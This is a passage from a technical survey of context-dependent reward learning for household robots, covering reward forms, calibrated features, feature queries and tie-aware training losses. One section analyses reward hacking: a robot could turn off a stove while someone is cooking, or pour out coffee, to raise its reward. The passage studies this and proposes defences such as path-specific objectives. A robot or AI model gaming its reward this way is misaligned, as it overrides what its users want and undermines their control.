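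Computed weights are hard to reuse when priorities change, because each weight combines a feature's saliency with the person's priorities. The designer can address this by treating the priorities as part of the context. In a driving simulation by Belogolovsky and colleagues, the context determined how much speed, staying on the road and avoiding collisions mattered, so the same function could serve an ambulance and a bus. With this approach, the demonstrations have to cover different priorities as well as different surroundings. The designer could also split each weight into a fixed priority and a context-dependent multiplier, which makes this form similar to calibrated features.

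### A switch that decides which features count

Sometimes context only decides whether a feature matters at all. The reward can then multiply each term by a switch:

R(s) = m₁(c)w₁φ₁(s) + m₂(c)w₂φ₂(s) + …

where each m is 0 or 1. With the stove off, the switch on stove distance is 0 and the robot ignores the stove.

The best-known example comes from driving. Ghosal and colleagues point out that a self-driving car should usually ignore the speed of the car in the next lane, whose driver may be running a red light or slowing to turn left. At a crosswalk, though, that car's braking may be the only sign of a pedestrian hidden behind it. Many earlier methods made predictors more robust by choosing one set of misleading features and ignoring them everywhere. Here, ignoring the neighbouring car's speed everywhere could mean hitting the pedestrian, while using it everywhere would make the self-driving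 car brake for no reason and risk a rear-end collision. If every feature matters in some context, these methods have nothing to ignore and reduce to ordinary training.

Their own method has two stages. People mark which features matter in a small share of the training examples, and a model learns to predict these marks for the rest. A second model then learns the task while the training procedure scrambles or blanks out the features marked as irrelevant, so it can't rely on them. Nobody has to list the contexts. A driver can easily say that the next car's speed matters in this scene without first deciding that crosswalks form a separate category.

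Ghosal and colleagues report gains of around 15% in control, 6% in image classification and 5% on real driving data. The control task was to imitate an expert getting an underpowered car out of a valley. In places where the speed reading was noisy, the previous action helped indicate which way the car was heading, but it was misleading elsewhere. The two-stage method scored −139.5 and the best alternative scored −170.4 (closer to zero is better).

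The other gains need some qualification. In the image task, models had to recognize birds, some of them blurred and cropped so that the background became useful. Accuracy on the hardest group of images was 72.8%, against 67% for ordinary training. But a method with context labels on every training image reached 73%, so the advantage over that method was needing annotations on only 10% of the images. On the driving data, removing irrelevant road users from the test scenes reduced the error in predicting a vehicle's path from 0.817 to 0.774. Using the human annotations directly, without a model to extend them to the rest of the data, already reduced it to 0.801.

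These experiments trained classifiers, imitators and path predictors. A later one applied a switch to robot rewards. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, had a robot arm hand over a coffee mug near a laptop, a table and a person. A language model read an instruction such as "Stay away from the laptop", together with a demonstration, and marked which of the 19 numbers in the state were relevant. Setting the other numbers to zero would be risky, since one wrong mark could permanently hide the laptop from the reward. Hwang and colleagues instead added a penalty during training:

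penalty = λ × sum of |R(s with one irrelevant number changed) − R(s)|

where λ sets its strength. The reward learns to ignore irrelevant numbers, but it can still use one if the demonstrations strongly suggest that the mark was wrong. In simulation and on a real arm, the method did up to 15% better than earlier rewards conditioned on language, with up to 4.7 times less data. The switch followed the instruction, however, and not the physical surroundings. The experiment therefore didn't test whether the language model would notice that stove distance stops mattering when someone turns off the burner.

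A switch is easy to reuse because it is separate from the weights. If the fixed-preference hypothesis holds, the robot needs only new weights for a new household. However, a switch can't represent degrees of heat. Wherever the designer sets the threshold, the robot treats a burner just below it as completely cold and one just above it as fully hot.

### A priority order that changes by region

All the rewards so far allow trade-offs, so enough extra distance from the laptop can make up for passing closer to a hot stove. A strict priority order, called a *lexicographic* order, doesn't allow this. The robot compares two options on the most important objective and looks at the next one only if they tie. With three objectives, the reward is a list:

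R(s) = (R₁(s), R₂(s), R₃(s)), compared in the order that context c sets

*Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (Rustagi, Anand and Saisubramanian, 2025) lets the priority order of objectives change from place to place. In its example, a car's first priority is travel time on a highway, pedestrian safety in a busy part of the city, and avoiding uneven ground in a construction zone. Where two contexts overlap, a ranking of the contexts determines which one applies.

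A single reward number can't, in general, represent strict priorities. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) states this result for costs that vary continuously. To see why, suppose a reward put stove distance first and laptop distance second. At any given stove distance, being far from the laptop must score higher than being near it, so each stove distance takes up its own interval of reward values. The intervals can't overlap, because a greater stove distance always scores higher, whatever the laptop distance. Each interval therefore contains a fraction that no other interval contains. But there are more possible distances than fractions, so no such reward can exist.

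Real sensors have limited resolution, which makes this less of an obstacle in practice. If both distances come in whole steps from 0 to 100, a weight of 101 on the stove and 1 on the laptop reproduces the strict order exactly. Under this order, one extra step of distance from the stove outweighs any amount of danger to the laptop. A designer who wants priorities without this behaviour needs coarse objectives, such as a yes-or-no measure of safe distance from the stove. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) works out when preferences require an order of this kind. It also proves that there is still a best policy whose choice depends only on the current state.

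A more practical problem is that combining policies from different contexts can send the robot in circles. Rustagi and colleagues first compute a policy for each context as if that context applied everywhere, and then use each policy in its own region. If avoiding heat comes first in the zone around the stove and the shortest route comes first elsewhere, the robot may step out of the zone to get away from the heat, then step back in because the shortest route passes the stove. It would keep repeating these steps and never deliver the cup, even though each step is right for its region.

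To find such loops, the algorithm gives the goal a value of 1 and passes the value backwards along the moves that the joined policy would make. The robot can never reach the goal from any state whose value stays at zero. The algorithm starts the repair with the lowest-ranked context involved. It keeps the robot's moves in all higher-ranked contexts unchanged, plans again for the rest, and checks for loops. If any remain, it includes the next context up and repeats. This always works if a loop-free policy exists, which Rustagi and colleagues assume.

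The method was tested on three simulated tasks and on a case where the robot had to infer from ten expert demonstrations which context applied where.

| Share of trials that reached the goal | No loop repair | Loop repair | Loop repair, inferred contexts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwater sample collection | 88.4% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Warehouse delivery | 83.0% | 100% | 96.4% |
| Taxi | 95.2% | 100% | 62.8% |

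On a small wheeled robot in a mock warehouse, the unrepaired policy never reached the goal. Inferring the contexts worked much less reliably for the taxi, and the results varied widely. The method treats a context as possible in a state if that context's policy would make the same move as the expert. The policies for several contexts often choose the same move, and the demonstrations don't visit every state, so some of the inferred contexts are wrong.

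In a follow-up, *Multi-Robot Coordination for Planning under Context Uncertainty*, Rustagi, Wray and Saisubramanian (2026) studied robots that don't know the context at first. The robots travel to landmarks where joint measurements reveal the context, then plan under the order that context sets. In their setting, the context is the same everywhere and never changes, so the approach suits a team that must find out what sort of site it is on better than it suits a kitchen where burners go on and off.

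A priority order is the easiest form to revise when the person's priorities change. Someone states a new order, the separate objectives stay as they are, and the robot replans without learning anything new.

### One network, or a representation shared across tasks

The designer can also avoid choosing a structure at all and give a neural network both the base features and the whole state:

R(s) = g(φ(s), s)

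If stove heat is one of the 23 numbers in the state, the network can in principle learn that it changes the importance of stove distance, at any temperature and in any pattern. Nobody has to identify heat as the relevant context, but the network needs a lot of data. Hwang and colleagues point out that each comparison carries at most one bit of information, and that learning a single reward this way often takes thousands of comparisons. With few examples, a network also tends to learn coincidental patterns, such as a laptop being on the left in most demonstrations. Biedenkapp similarly writes that for policies, adding the context to the other inputs is "no silver bullet". It suits some learning algorithms better than others and may require quite different training settings.

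A network that learns one person's reward also mixes that person's priorities with everything else. Multi-task learning tries to separate them by training on many people or tasks at once:

R_k(s) = w_k · z(s)

Here z is a representation that all tasks share, and w_k contains the weights for task k. If many of the tasks involve a stove, z may come to represent something like "distance from the stove, adjusted for heat", and a new person would then need only new weights. But training doesn't require this, and the network may spread heat, distance and priorities across z in a way that works for the training tasks but fails on the next one. A fixed number of answers must also be divided among all the tasks.

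Meta-learning has a similar aim, but trains the system to adapt to a new task from a few examples. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues cite evidence that ordinary training on many tasks, followed by further training on the new one, works as well as meta-learning with less computation. They therefore compare calibrated features with a shared representation, and find that calibrated features perform better in simulation.

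Newer methods assume some structure again. *ConTraIRL* (2026) splits each context into how the environment behaves and what the goal is, and learns a reward that should transfer to new combinations. Each environment and each goal must have appeared in training in some other combination, and the method also uses a few examples from the new one. A robot that had poured in one kitchen and chopped in another could then be ready to chop in the first, but not in a third kitchen that behaved differently from both. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) instead assumes that small changes in context have roughly proportional effects, and uses this to generate training data for nearby contexts. It trains policies when the reward is already known. Its assumption would suit a burner that warms up slowly better than a switch between two kinds of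 task.

### Comparing the forms

The sixth form, calibrated features, uses one fixed set of reward weights. For each base feature, the robot learns a function that adjusts the feature's value according to the state, so that R(s) = w · φ′(φ(s), s). The person teaches each function by answering questions about that feature alone, and the robot can reuse the function with new weights.

The percentages above come from different tasks and different baselines, so they can't rank the forms. The structural differences are a better guide.

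| Form | Must someone name the contexts? | Can context vary continuously? | Data needed | What survives a change of priorities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate rewards | Yes, unless the learner groups the data | No | Enough for every context, including rare ones | Only the base features |
| Computed weights | Usually the variables; not in the work of Rosbach and colleagues | Yes | Examples from varied contexts, all training one function | Little, unless priorities are an input or a separate factor |
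| Switch | No, but someone marks relevant features | No | Marks on a fraction of the data, plus ordinary training data | The switch |
| Priority order | Yes | No | None if people state the orders and regions | The objectives; people restate the order |
| One network | No | Yes | The most | Nothing |
| Shared representation | No | Yes | Answers from many people or tasks | The representation, if it fits the new task |
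| Calibrated features | No, but the base features need names | Yes | Answers about each affected feature, then a few about overall preference | The calibrated features, if the fixed-preference hypothesis holds |

A designer can first check whether any objective must always take priority over the others, such as keeping a knife away from people. If so, the designer can define that objective coarsely, put it at the top of a priority order, and use a different form for everything below it. If there are only a few contexts, and each is easy to recognize and common enough to provide its own data, separate rewards are the easiest to learn and check. If a feature either counts fully or not at all, a switch is enough.

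When the effect of context is gradual, the choice depends mostly on whether priorities will change. If a robot works for one person and measures the relevant variables, it can compute its weights from them, preferably with a nonlinear function. Calibrated features suit a robot that will serve many households, if people can name the base features. If nobody can name the features and data is plentiful, a single network makes sense, or a shared representation if the data comes from many people or tasks.

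## Calibrated features: reshaping a feature by the state

A calibrated feature is a function that takes one base feature together with the whole state and returns a new value between 0 and 1. The reward is a weighted sum of the new values:

R(s) = w₁φ′₁(φ₁(s), s) + w₂φ′₂(φ₂(s), s) + w₃φ′₃(φ₃(s), s)

If φ₁ is the distance from the stove, a high value of φ′₁ means that the robot's distance from the stove is appropriate for its current surroundings. When the stove is off, any distance is appropriate, so φ′₁ should be equally high wherever the robot's hand is. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues train a small neural network for each function.

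The function returns a reshaped feature, not the feature's saliency. A saliency would act like a computed weight, which scales a feature equally over its whole range. Reshaping a distance feature can make the first few centimetres worthless and the next few valuable, and the context can move the valuable stretch nearer or farther.

A feature that context doesn't affect keeps its base value. In the experiments where context affects only one feature, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues assume that the person can say which one, and they leave the other features unchanged. This reduces the number of questions needed. It also preserves the scale that the designer chose for those features, which may not be recoverable from comparisons.

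### The stove function

The earlier stove values for paths A and B came from the simulated people's formula. The robot never sees the formula and has to approximate it from answers. With stove distance φ and heat c both running from 0 to 1, the calibrated value is

- 1 if c = 0
- (φ + 1)² + 2(c − 1)² − 3 if c > 0, with results below 0 raised to 0 and results above 1 lowered to 1.

At distance 0.75 and half heat, for example, the value is 3.06 + 0.5 − 3 = 0.56.

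| Stove distance | Off | 1% heat | 25% heat | 50% heat | Full heat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.38 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest minus smallest value | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.34 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

The bottom two rows show saliency, measured as the standard deviation of values across positions. This calculation treats the hand as equally likely to be at any distance.

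Neither measure increases steadily with heat, because heat mainly changes the distances over which the value rises. The gap between the largest and smallest values jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as heat is above zero, then stays there. The standard deviation is higher at a quarter of full heat than at full heat. The value climbs from 0 to 1 between distances 0 and 0.41 just above zero heat, and between 0.73 and 1 at full heat. Moving from 0.75 to 1 therefore raises the value by 0.94 at full heat but not at all at a quarter heat, while moving from 0 to 0.5 raises it by 0.38 at a quarter heat but not at all at full heat.

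The flat stretch at full heat would be a problem on a real robot. A hand directly over the burner scores 0, and so does a hand at 0.7. If an obstacle kept the arm from moving beyond 0.7, the stove term would not reward backing away from the burner. A similar function could avoid this problem by having at least a slight slope everywhere that distance matters.

The formula also differs from the paper's description. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues write that at the slightest increase in temperature, only keeping well away from the stove best respects stove distance. But at 1% heat, the formula already gives the full value at a normalized distance of 0.43. The simulator caps stove distance at 0.8, so this is about 34 cm if its units are metres and the smallest recorded distance is close to zero. The full value requires the maximum distance only at full heat.

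The abrupt change is directly above the burner, where the value drops from 1 to 0 as soon as the heat is above zero. On a real robot, a slightly noisy heat sensor could make the value switch between the two. In simulation, the stove's heat is a random number between 0 and 1, so the stove is completely off in almost no training states.

### Sharpness, fullness and weight

Utensil sharpness affects two features. The first is the utensil's distance from the person. Even a dull utensil should stay some distance away, and this minimum distance grows with sharpness until it reaches the edge of the robot's workspace. The second is how directly the utensil points at the person. Pointing it straight at them is bad even if it is dull, and pointing it slightly towards them is worse if it is sharp, but pointing it well away is fine at any sharpness.

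An empty cup may pass over the laptop at any angle. Once the cup holds some liquid, in most cases only an upright cup at the maximum distance fully satisfies the functions. For a full cup, the laptop-distance value stays at 0 until the cup is 87% of the way to the maximum distance, then climbs to 0.5 and jumps to 1 at the maximum.

The robot can carry a light block at any height and almost directly above the laptop, but it should keep a heavy one close to the table and well away from the laptop. The base feature for height goes up as the hand rises, but its calibrated value goes down, so calibration can reverse a feature's direction as well as stretch it.

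### Where the separation comes from

The reward formula doesn't guarantee that the calibrated features capture saliency and the weights capture the person's general preference. Each function receives the whole state, so the stove function could also depend on laptop distance and cup fullness. In the extreme case, φ′₁ could return the entire reward, rescaled to between 0 and 1, with the other two weights set to zero. If the robot learned everything from overall preferences, this solution would fit them as well as the intended one.

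Decision theorists had met a similar problem in models that add up terms with shared inputs. Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, point out that utility can "flow" from one term to another through a shared input. For example, suppose a stove term and a laptop term both depend on heat. Adding any function of heat to the first and subtracting it from the second leaves every total unchanged. In the paper's numerical example, such a shift changes one term's scores for two cases from 10 and 5 to 5 and 10. The designer therefore can't determine what either term means from the total.

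The separation has to come from the questions. If a person answers questions about stove distance alone, the stove function learned from those answers should not depend on the laptop. Braziunas and Boutilier use a stricter version. They fix the inputs that link a term to its neighbours at reference values, ask only about that term, and then use a few questions about complete outcomes to put all the terms on one scale. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues let everything in the two states differ and rely on the person to ignore what the question doesn't mention. If the person instead picks the state they like better overall, the learned stove function will depend on the laptop.

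*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) relies on a similar separation. It uses spoken corrections to decide which features a robot should have and demonstrations to set their weights. It assumes that a correction such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" shows which features matter but not how much they matter.

Even a careful person may not completely separate saliency from preference. When the burner is lukewarm, a cautious person may say that a hand at 0.5 respects stove distance less well than a hand at 0.9, while a hurried person may say that both respect it equally well. The stove function would then contain some of the person's general caution, and learning new weights wouldn't remove it. The simulations can't show whether this happens, because the simulated people's true rewards are weighted sums of calibrated features that never change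 with the weights. A direct test would ask the same person the same feature questions twice, once when speed matters most to them and once when safety does. If the answers differ, the person's priorities affect the calibrated feature.

### Comparisons fix an order, but rewards need spacing

Even if people answer every feature question without error, their answers show only which of two states respects the stove better, not by how much. A function that returned the cube of every correct value would give the same answers, because cubing numbers between 0 and 1 doesn't change their order. But it does change the gaps between them, and a weighted sum depends on those gaps.

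This can make the right choices impossible. The table shows four options with the stove at full heat, including the earlier paths A and B.

| Option | Correct stove value | Cubed stove value | Laptop distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.3 |
| C | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A person whose laptop weight is half the stove weight prefers B to A and C to D. With the correct stove values, any laptop weight between about 0.43 and 1.02 times the stove weight reproduces both choices. With the cubed values, choosing B over A requires a laptop weight below 0.38 times the stove weight, and choosing C over D requires one above 0.86 times. No weights satisfy both, even though the learned stove function matches the correct answer to every feature question.

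Forsey-Smerek and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons give only the order of a feature's values, not the size of the gaps between them. They give this as one reason the error in their learned features can be hard to reduce to zero, particularly for irregular functions such as distance from the person. The problem is smaller for functions with long flat stretches, because "equal" answers are enough to identify them. A function with only two levels has just one gap, and the feature's weight can set its size.

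People's mistakes in comparing options can help identify their reward function. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people make more errors when two options are close in value, so the error rate reveals the size of the gap. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) proves that noisy comparisons of this kind determine a reward more precisely than perfect ones. But the result assumes unlimited data and depends heavily on the exact form of the noise.

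Neither condition holds well in practice. The simulated people choose correctly 88% of the time when two values differ by 0.1 and 99.995% of the time when they differ by 0.5, so distinguishing a gap of 0.5 from one of 0.9 would take an unrealistic number of answers. The learner can only estimate large gaps by adding up many small ones.

Real people also make errors for reasons unrelated to the size of the gap. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) gives an example from language models. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling error, and nearly everyone prefers one without dangerous medical advice, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the two improvements as equally important.

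The learner can also make the opposite mistake. If people can't easily see how full a cup is, their answers will be close to random and the learner will conclude that fullness hardly matters. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are nearly equal from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. Comparisons alone can't separate these two explanations, however many are collected.

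Uneven attention can even change the order in which a learned reward ranks options. In Xing's example, three options are worth 2, 1 and 0. People compare the second and third carefully but pay little attention to comparisons that involve the first. For each pair, most people choose the better option, yet a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the second option above the first. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues reduced this risk in their user study by colouring the utensils differently, which made the context easier to see.

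### What rescaling and weights can repair

After training, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues rescale each network's output so that the smallest value seen in training becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. This corrects values that are all too high by the same amount, and gaps between values that are all too large by the same factor. The second error is bound to occur because the simulated people answer as if every gap were multiplied by 20, while the learner assumes a multiplier of 1.

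The weights can correct the same errors as rescaling, since doubling a feature has the same effect as doubling its weight, and adding a constant to a feature changes every reward equally. Rescaling mostly makes the weights easier to read and compare. Neither rescaling nor changing the weights can undo a nonlinear distortion such as cubing, which makes some differences between feature values too large and others too small.

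The designer should rescale the feature's values over all contexts together. Rescaling each context separately would stretch the tiny, meaningless differences a network produces for a cold stove to the full range from 0 to 1, so distance from a cold stove would seem to matter as much as distance from a hot one.

Learning a bend requires a different kind of information. In *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities* (2012), Braziunas and Boutilier use gambles. For the hot stove, they would ask whether a hand at distance 0.9 is better than a gamble that puts the hand at distance 1 with probability p and directly over the burner otherwise. If the person is indifferent at p = 0.61, the value at 0.9 is 0.61. They use simple comparisons to bound one value by another, gambles to fix the spacing between values within a term, and questions about complete outcomes to set the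 weights.

Another option is to ask people for prices. Whitfill and Slocum collected more than 25,000 judgments of how much labellers would pay to replace one chatbot answer with a better one. Labellers reported that naming a price took only 6–10% longer than a plain comparison. A model trained on the prices predicted new ones with 56% less squared error than a model trained on comparisons alone. Nobody seems to have tried this for distance from a stove, and people may find it odd to put a price on 10 cm of clearance.

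The overall preference questions may already contain some of the missing information. Choosing B over A and C over D ruled out the cubed stove values, because the laptop distances provided a scale for comparing the stove gaps. A linear reward on fixed calibrated features can't use this evidence to correct the features. A designer could add one adjustable, order-preserving curve per feature and fit the curves together with the weights. This would probably overfit with five or ten overall questions, but it may be worth trying with a few dozen.

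### Analysis: a context that reverses the preference

So far, context has only changed how much distance from the stove matters. It could also reverse the preference. If someone asks the robot to warm a plate and the burner is hot, the plate should be close to the stove, while a plastic cup should still stay away. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues didn't test this kind of reversal.

A calibrated feature can represent a preference for being nearer the stove if the state records what the robot is carrying, because the function doesn't have to rise with distance, as the height function for heavy blocks already shows. The difficulty is that asking in which state the robot better respects stove distance suggests that there is one right direction, and some people will think of safety and choose the farther state even while the plate is cold. If they choose the nearer one, the function has learned what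 they want from the task as well as how heat affects saliency, and it would need reteaching when they stopped wanting warm plates.

Reversing the weight doesn't work either. A negative weight on the stove function rewards low values, but at full heat the function has the same low value at every distance from 0 to 0.73. The robot would get the same reward for holding the plate most of the way across the distance range as for holding it at the stove. The function's shape suits keeping the plate away from heat, but not bringing it close.

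Two separate features would be clearer, one for the hand's distance from the burner and one for the plate's temperature, each with its own weight. The two would then conflict when the burner is hot, and people's answers to overall preference questions could determine how much risk to the hand to accept for a warm plate.

### Analysis: a robot that can turn the stove off

A second problem arises if the robot can change the context. The stove function returns 1 at any distance when the stove is off, so turning the stove off is the quickest way to improve the stove term. Doing so raises the reward for path A from 0.45 to 1.45, above path B's 0.76 at full heat. Unless something else in the reward discourages this, the robot will turn off the stove even while someone is cooking. Similarly, it could pour out a cup of coffee so that moving near the laptop no longer lowers its reward.

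The problem appears when the robot plans and can choose between a cold stove and a hot one. Reward accuracy wouldn't reveal it, because people asked about the two stoves at the same distance might well agree that the cold one is safer.

Changing the function's baseline can't remove the incentive. Suppose the designer adds some amount to the stove term whenever the stove is on, to cancel the gain from turning it off. The amount must be 1 for a hand directly over the burner at full heat, but 0 for a hand at the maximum distance. Any single amount leaves a reason to change the heat from at least one position, and an amount of 1 would reward the robot for turning the stove on and standing back. The same argument applies to any reward in which distance matters when the stove is hot but not when it is cold.

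A version of this loophole appears in formal methods, where tools build a robot's controller automatically from a logical specification, often of the form "if the surroundings meet this condition, the robot must do that". *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (2019) reports that such tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy the specification by preventing the condition from holding, and it gives a method that rules these controllers out. A kitchen planner could likewise reject any plan that does well only because it changed the heat.

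Causal diagrams can show where an agent might have an incentive to control a variable. In these diagrams, arrows run from the agent's decision to whatever it affects and on to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that a diagram allows an incentive to control a variable when a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. For the stove, the path runs from the robot's action through heat to the calibrated feature. If the robot can't reach the knob, the first arrow is missing, so the robot has no incentive to control the heat.

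If the robot can reach the stove's knob, the designer can keep its influence on the stove's heat from affecting planning. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) develops objectives that ignore influence through parts of the world the agent shouldn't manipulate. The planner would score each plan using the heat the stove would have had if the robot had left it alone, so turning the stove off would earn no reward.

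This fix has drawbacks. A robot that turned the stove off at someone's request would keep avoiding the cold burner until the designer's software updated the heat value used for planning. The robot would also have no reason to protect the burner's setting, so it might still bump the knob while passing. A designer who wants the robot to leave the burner's setting alone should add that as a separate feature, with an exception for direct requests.

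## Asking about one feature at a time, and training on the answers

To teach a calibrated feature, a person answers *contextual feature queries*. Each query shows two states and asks in which of them the robot better respects a single named feature. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues' procedure has five steps:

1. The designer names a base feature, such as stove distance.
2. The person says whether context affects it. If not, the robot keeps the base feature and asks nothing about it.
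3. The robot shows two states, which can differ in stove heat as well as in the position of the hand.
4. It asks in which state the robot better respects "the feature of stove distance given its context".
5. The person picks the first state, the second state or "States are equal". The training program records this as 1, 0 or 0.5.

Including "given its context" in the question can change the answer. Suppose one state has a full cup at 90% of the maximum distance from the laptop, and the other has an empty cup directly above the laptop. Someone asked which cup is farther away would pick the full one, but if asked which state better respects laptop distance given its context, they should pick the one with the empty cup, because it has nothing to spill. The simulated people's laptop function gives 0.12 for the full cup and 1 for the empty one. Similarly, if two states differ only in distance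 from a cold stove, the person should rate them as equal.

In their user study, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first asked people to write a sentence or two about how stove heat should affect the hand's distance from the stove. This steered everyone towards one context element so that the researchers could plot the results. The training doesn't require anyone to name the element.

### Why not ask which state is better overall?

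Paths A and B from earlier show how these questions differ from reward queries. Path A passes closer to the stove, and path B passes closer to the laptop.

| Question | Stove off | Full heat |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which better respects stove distance? | Equal | B |
| Which better respects laptop distance? | A | A |
| Which do you prefer overall? | A | B |

The overall answers show that heat reversed the preference, but not whether it made stove distance matter more or laptop distance matter less. Of the feature answers, only the one about the stove changed, so heat made stove distance matter more.

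Overall answers can also hide the effect completely. If the laptop weight were 1.2 times the stove weight instead of half of it, the person would choose A in both contexts, and reward queries about these two paths would suggest that heat made no difference. The answers about stove distance would still show the effect of heat, provided that the person's priorities don't influence those answers.

However, feature answers contain no information about trade-offs between features. Merker and colleagues found this problem with a related method, which asks people to compare two movements while focusing on the features that earlier demonstrations taught badly. In simulations with one such feature, the learned reward improved quickly over the first few questions and then got worse, because the answers didn't show how to balance that feature against the others. The robot therefore still needs some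 reward queries to set the weights.

Their user study gives some reason to think that people can focus on a named feature. Twelve people compared movements of a robot arm carrying a mug, with and without a message naming the feature to focus on. The message significantly improved the learned reward after ten questions, and people found the questions easier and less work. Some disliked the restriction, though. One wasn't "sure how much to prioritize" the named feature over everything else, which suggests that this person was still thinking about the overall trade-off. Asking which state better respects a feature may avoid some of this confusion, because it doesn't ask for a preference.

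### What a tie answer means

A tie button lets a person tell the robot in one answer that neither of two positions near a cold stove is better. Without the button, the person would have to guess, and the robot would learn that one position was better. Repeating the question would help only slowly. If ten such answers are coin flips, there is about a one in three chance that they split 7–3 or more unevenly, which would look like a real preference.

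Ties are most informative when the two states differ a lot in the base feature. If a person says that distances of 0.1 and 0.9 from a cold stove are equal, distance probably doesn't matter there, but the robot learns almost nothing about heat from the same answer about 0.50 and 0.51. A tie can mean either that the feature doesn't matter or that the states are too similar. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes this ambiguity in its feature-by-feature comparisons, where the absence of an answer "signals lack of salience as much as similarity". The two states should have equal values either way, but the reason for the tie matters when the network generalizes, since a tie caused by a cold burner should extend to every other distance from that burner.

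Two states can also tie because they are equally bad. This is by far the most common kind of tie with the simulated people's stove formula. If stove heat is random and the hand is equally likely to be at any distance, about 30 in 100 random pairs tie. In about 26 of those 30, both hands are too close to a hot stove and both values are 0. The choice of which pairs to show is important because almost none of these ties involve a stove that is completely off, so random pairs give the robot little direct evidence that distance stops mattering in that context.

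The robot also can't tell from ties between cold-stove states whether those positions are all good or all bad. To learn that, it needs comparisons across contexts, such as between a hand near a cold burner and a hand near a hot one. Without them, it could choose wrongly, but only between options that differ in heat.

The simulated people answer "equal" only if the true values differ by 0.01 or less. At half heat and a stove distance of 0.75, that corresponds to moving the hand about 2 mm, if the simulator's units are metres. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues tried three thresholds, found nearly identical results, and chose 0.01 because it was the coarsest and most realistic. A real person would probably call many more pairs equal, so these tests provide little evidence of how well the method handles ties in human answers.

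The interface has no "I don't know" button, so someone who can't tell which state is better may also press "States are equal". Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, included such an option. They asked people to compare two simulated car journeys and say which feature was most responsible for their preference. If a person didn't know, the learner ignored that part of the answer. In a simulation, allowing skips raised the probability that the learner gave to the true weights after 40 questions from 0.012 to 0.016. However, the probability fell to 0.003 when the learner also tried to predict skips while choosing its questions. A designer of contextual feature queries could add a skip button and discard skipped questions without trying to predict them.

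### The training loss

The network starts out with random settings and gives each state a value. Training then adjusts the settings to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the values fit the answers. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues use the Bradley–Terry model again, with the network's values for the two states, v₁ and v₂, in place of the rewards. If P is the predicted chance that the person picks the first state, the loss for one answer is the cross-entropy:

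loss = −y log P − (1 − y) log(1 − P)

where y is the recorded answer (1, 0 or 0.5) and log is the natural logarithm. Suppose the network currently gives the two states values of 0.8 and 0.3. The difference is 0.5, so P = 0.62.

| Answer | Loss with values 0.8 and 0.3 | Loss with equal values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First state | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| Second state | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Tie | 0.72 | 0.69 |

If the person picks the first state, the loss is already fairly low, and training can lower it further by moving the values apart. If the person says the states are equal, the loss can't go below 0.69, and it reaches that minimum only when the two values are the same.

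A tie has a much weaker effect than a choice here. Making the values equal lowers the loss on a tie by only 0.03 but changes the loss on either choice by more than 0.2. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues therefore multiply the loss on ties by 10. Suppose a person answers the same question twice, once with a tie and once with the first state. The extra weight reduces the difference in values that minimizes the loss from 1.10 to 0.18, which lowers the first state's chance of being chosen from 75% to 55%.

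The full loss over N answers is

L = (1/N) × [10 × (sum of tie losses) + (sum of choice losses) + 0.0001 × (sum of v₁² + v₂² over all pairs)]

The last term penalizes large values. Without it, the difference between two states' values would grow indefinitely if a person always preferred one to the other, because the choice loss keeps falling as the values move apart. For a single pair with consistent answers, the penalty would stop the difference at about 6.6.

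### Are ties worth ten times as much?

Recording a tie as 0.5 treats it as half a win and half a loss. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) notes that earlier chatbot rankings did the same. This is a workaround, because the Bradley–Terry model assigns no probability to ties.

Statisticians have had proper tie models since the 1960s. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) describes two of them in work on training language models. The Rao–Kupper model adds a threshold below which the judge can't distinguish the options. The Davidson model makes the chance of a tie proportional to the geometric mean of the chances of the two choices:

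P(tie) ∝ ν × exp((v₁ + v₂)/2)

where ν sets how common ties are. With ν = 1 and the same values of 0.8 and 0.3, the model gives a 42% chance of the first state, 25% of the second and 33% of a tie. The learner could estimate ν from how often a particular person says "equal". *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) reports benefits from modelling ties in this general way, but leaves tests on human-labelled data with ties to future work.

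But the Davidson model wouldn't replace the factor of 10, because for small differences a tie pulls the two values together slightly less under that model than under the half-and-half method. The factor is better understood as a decision to trust ties more than choices. With that factor, if 30 of 100 answers are ties, they carry about four fifths of the total weight on answers.

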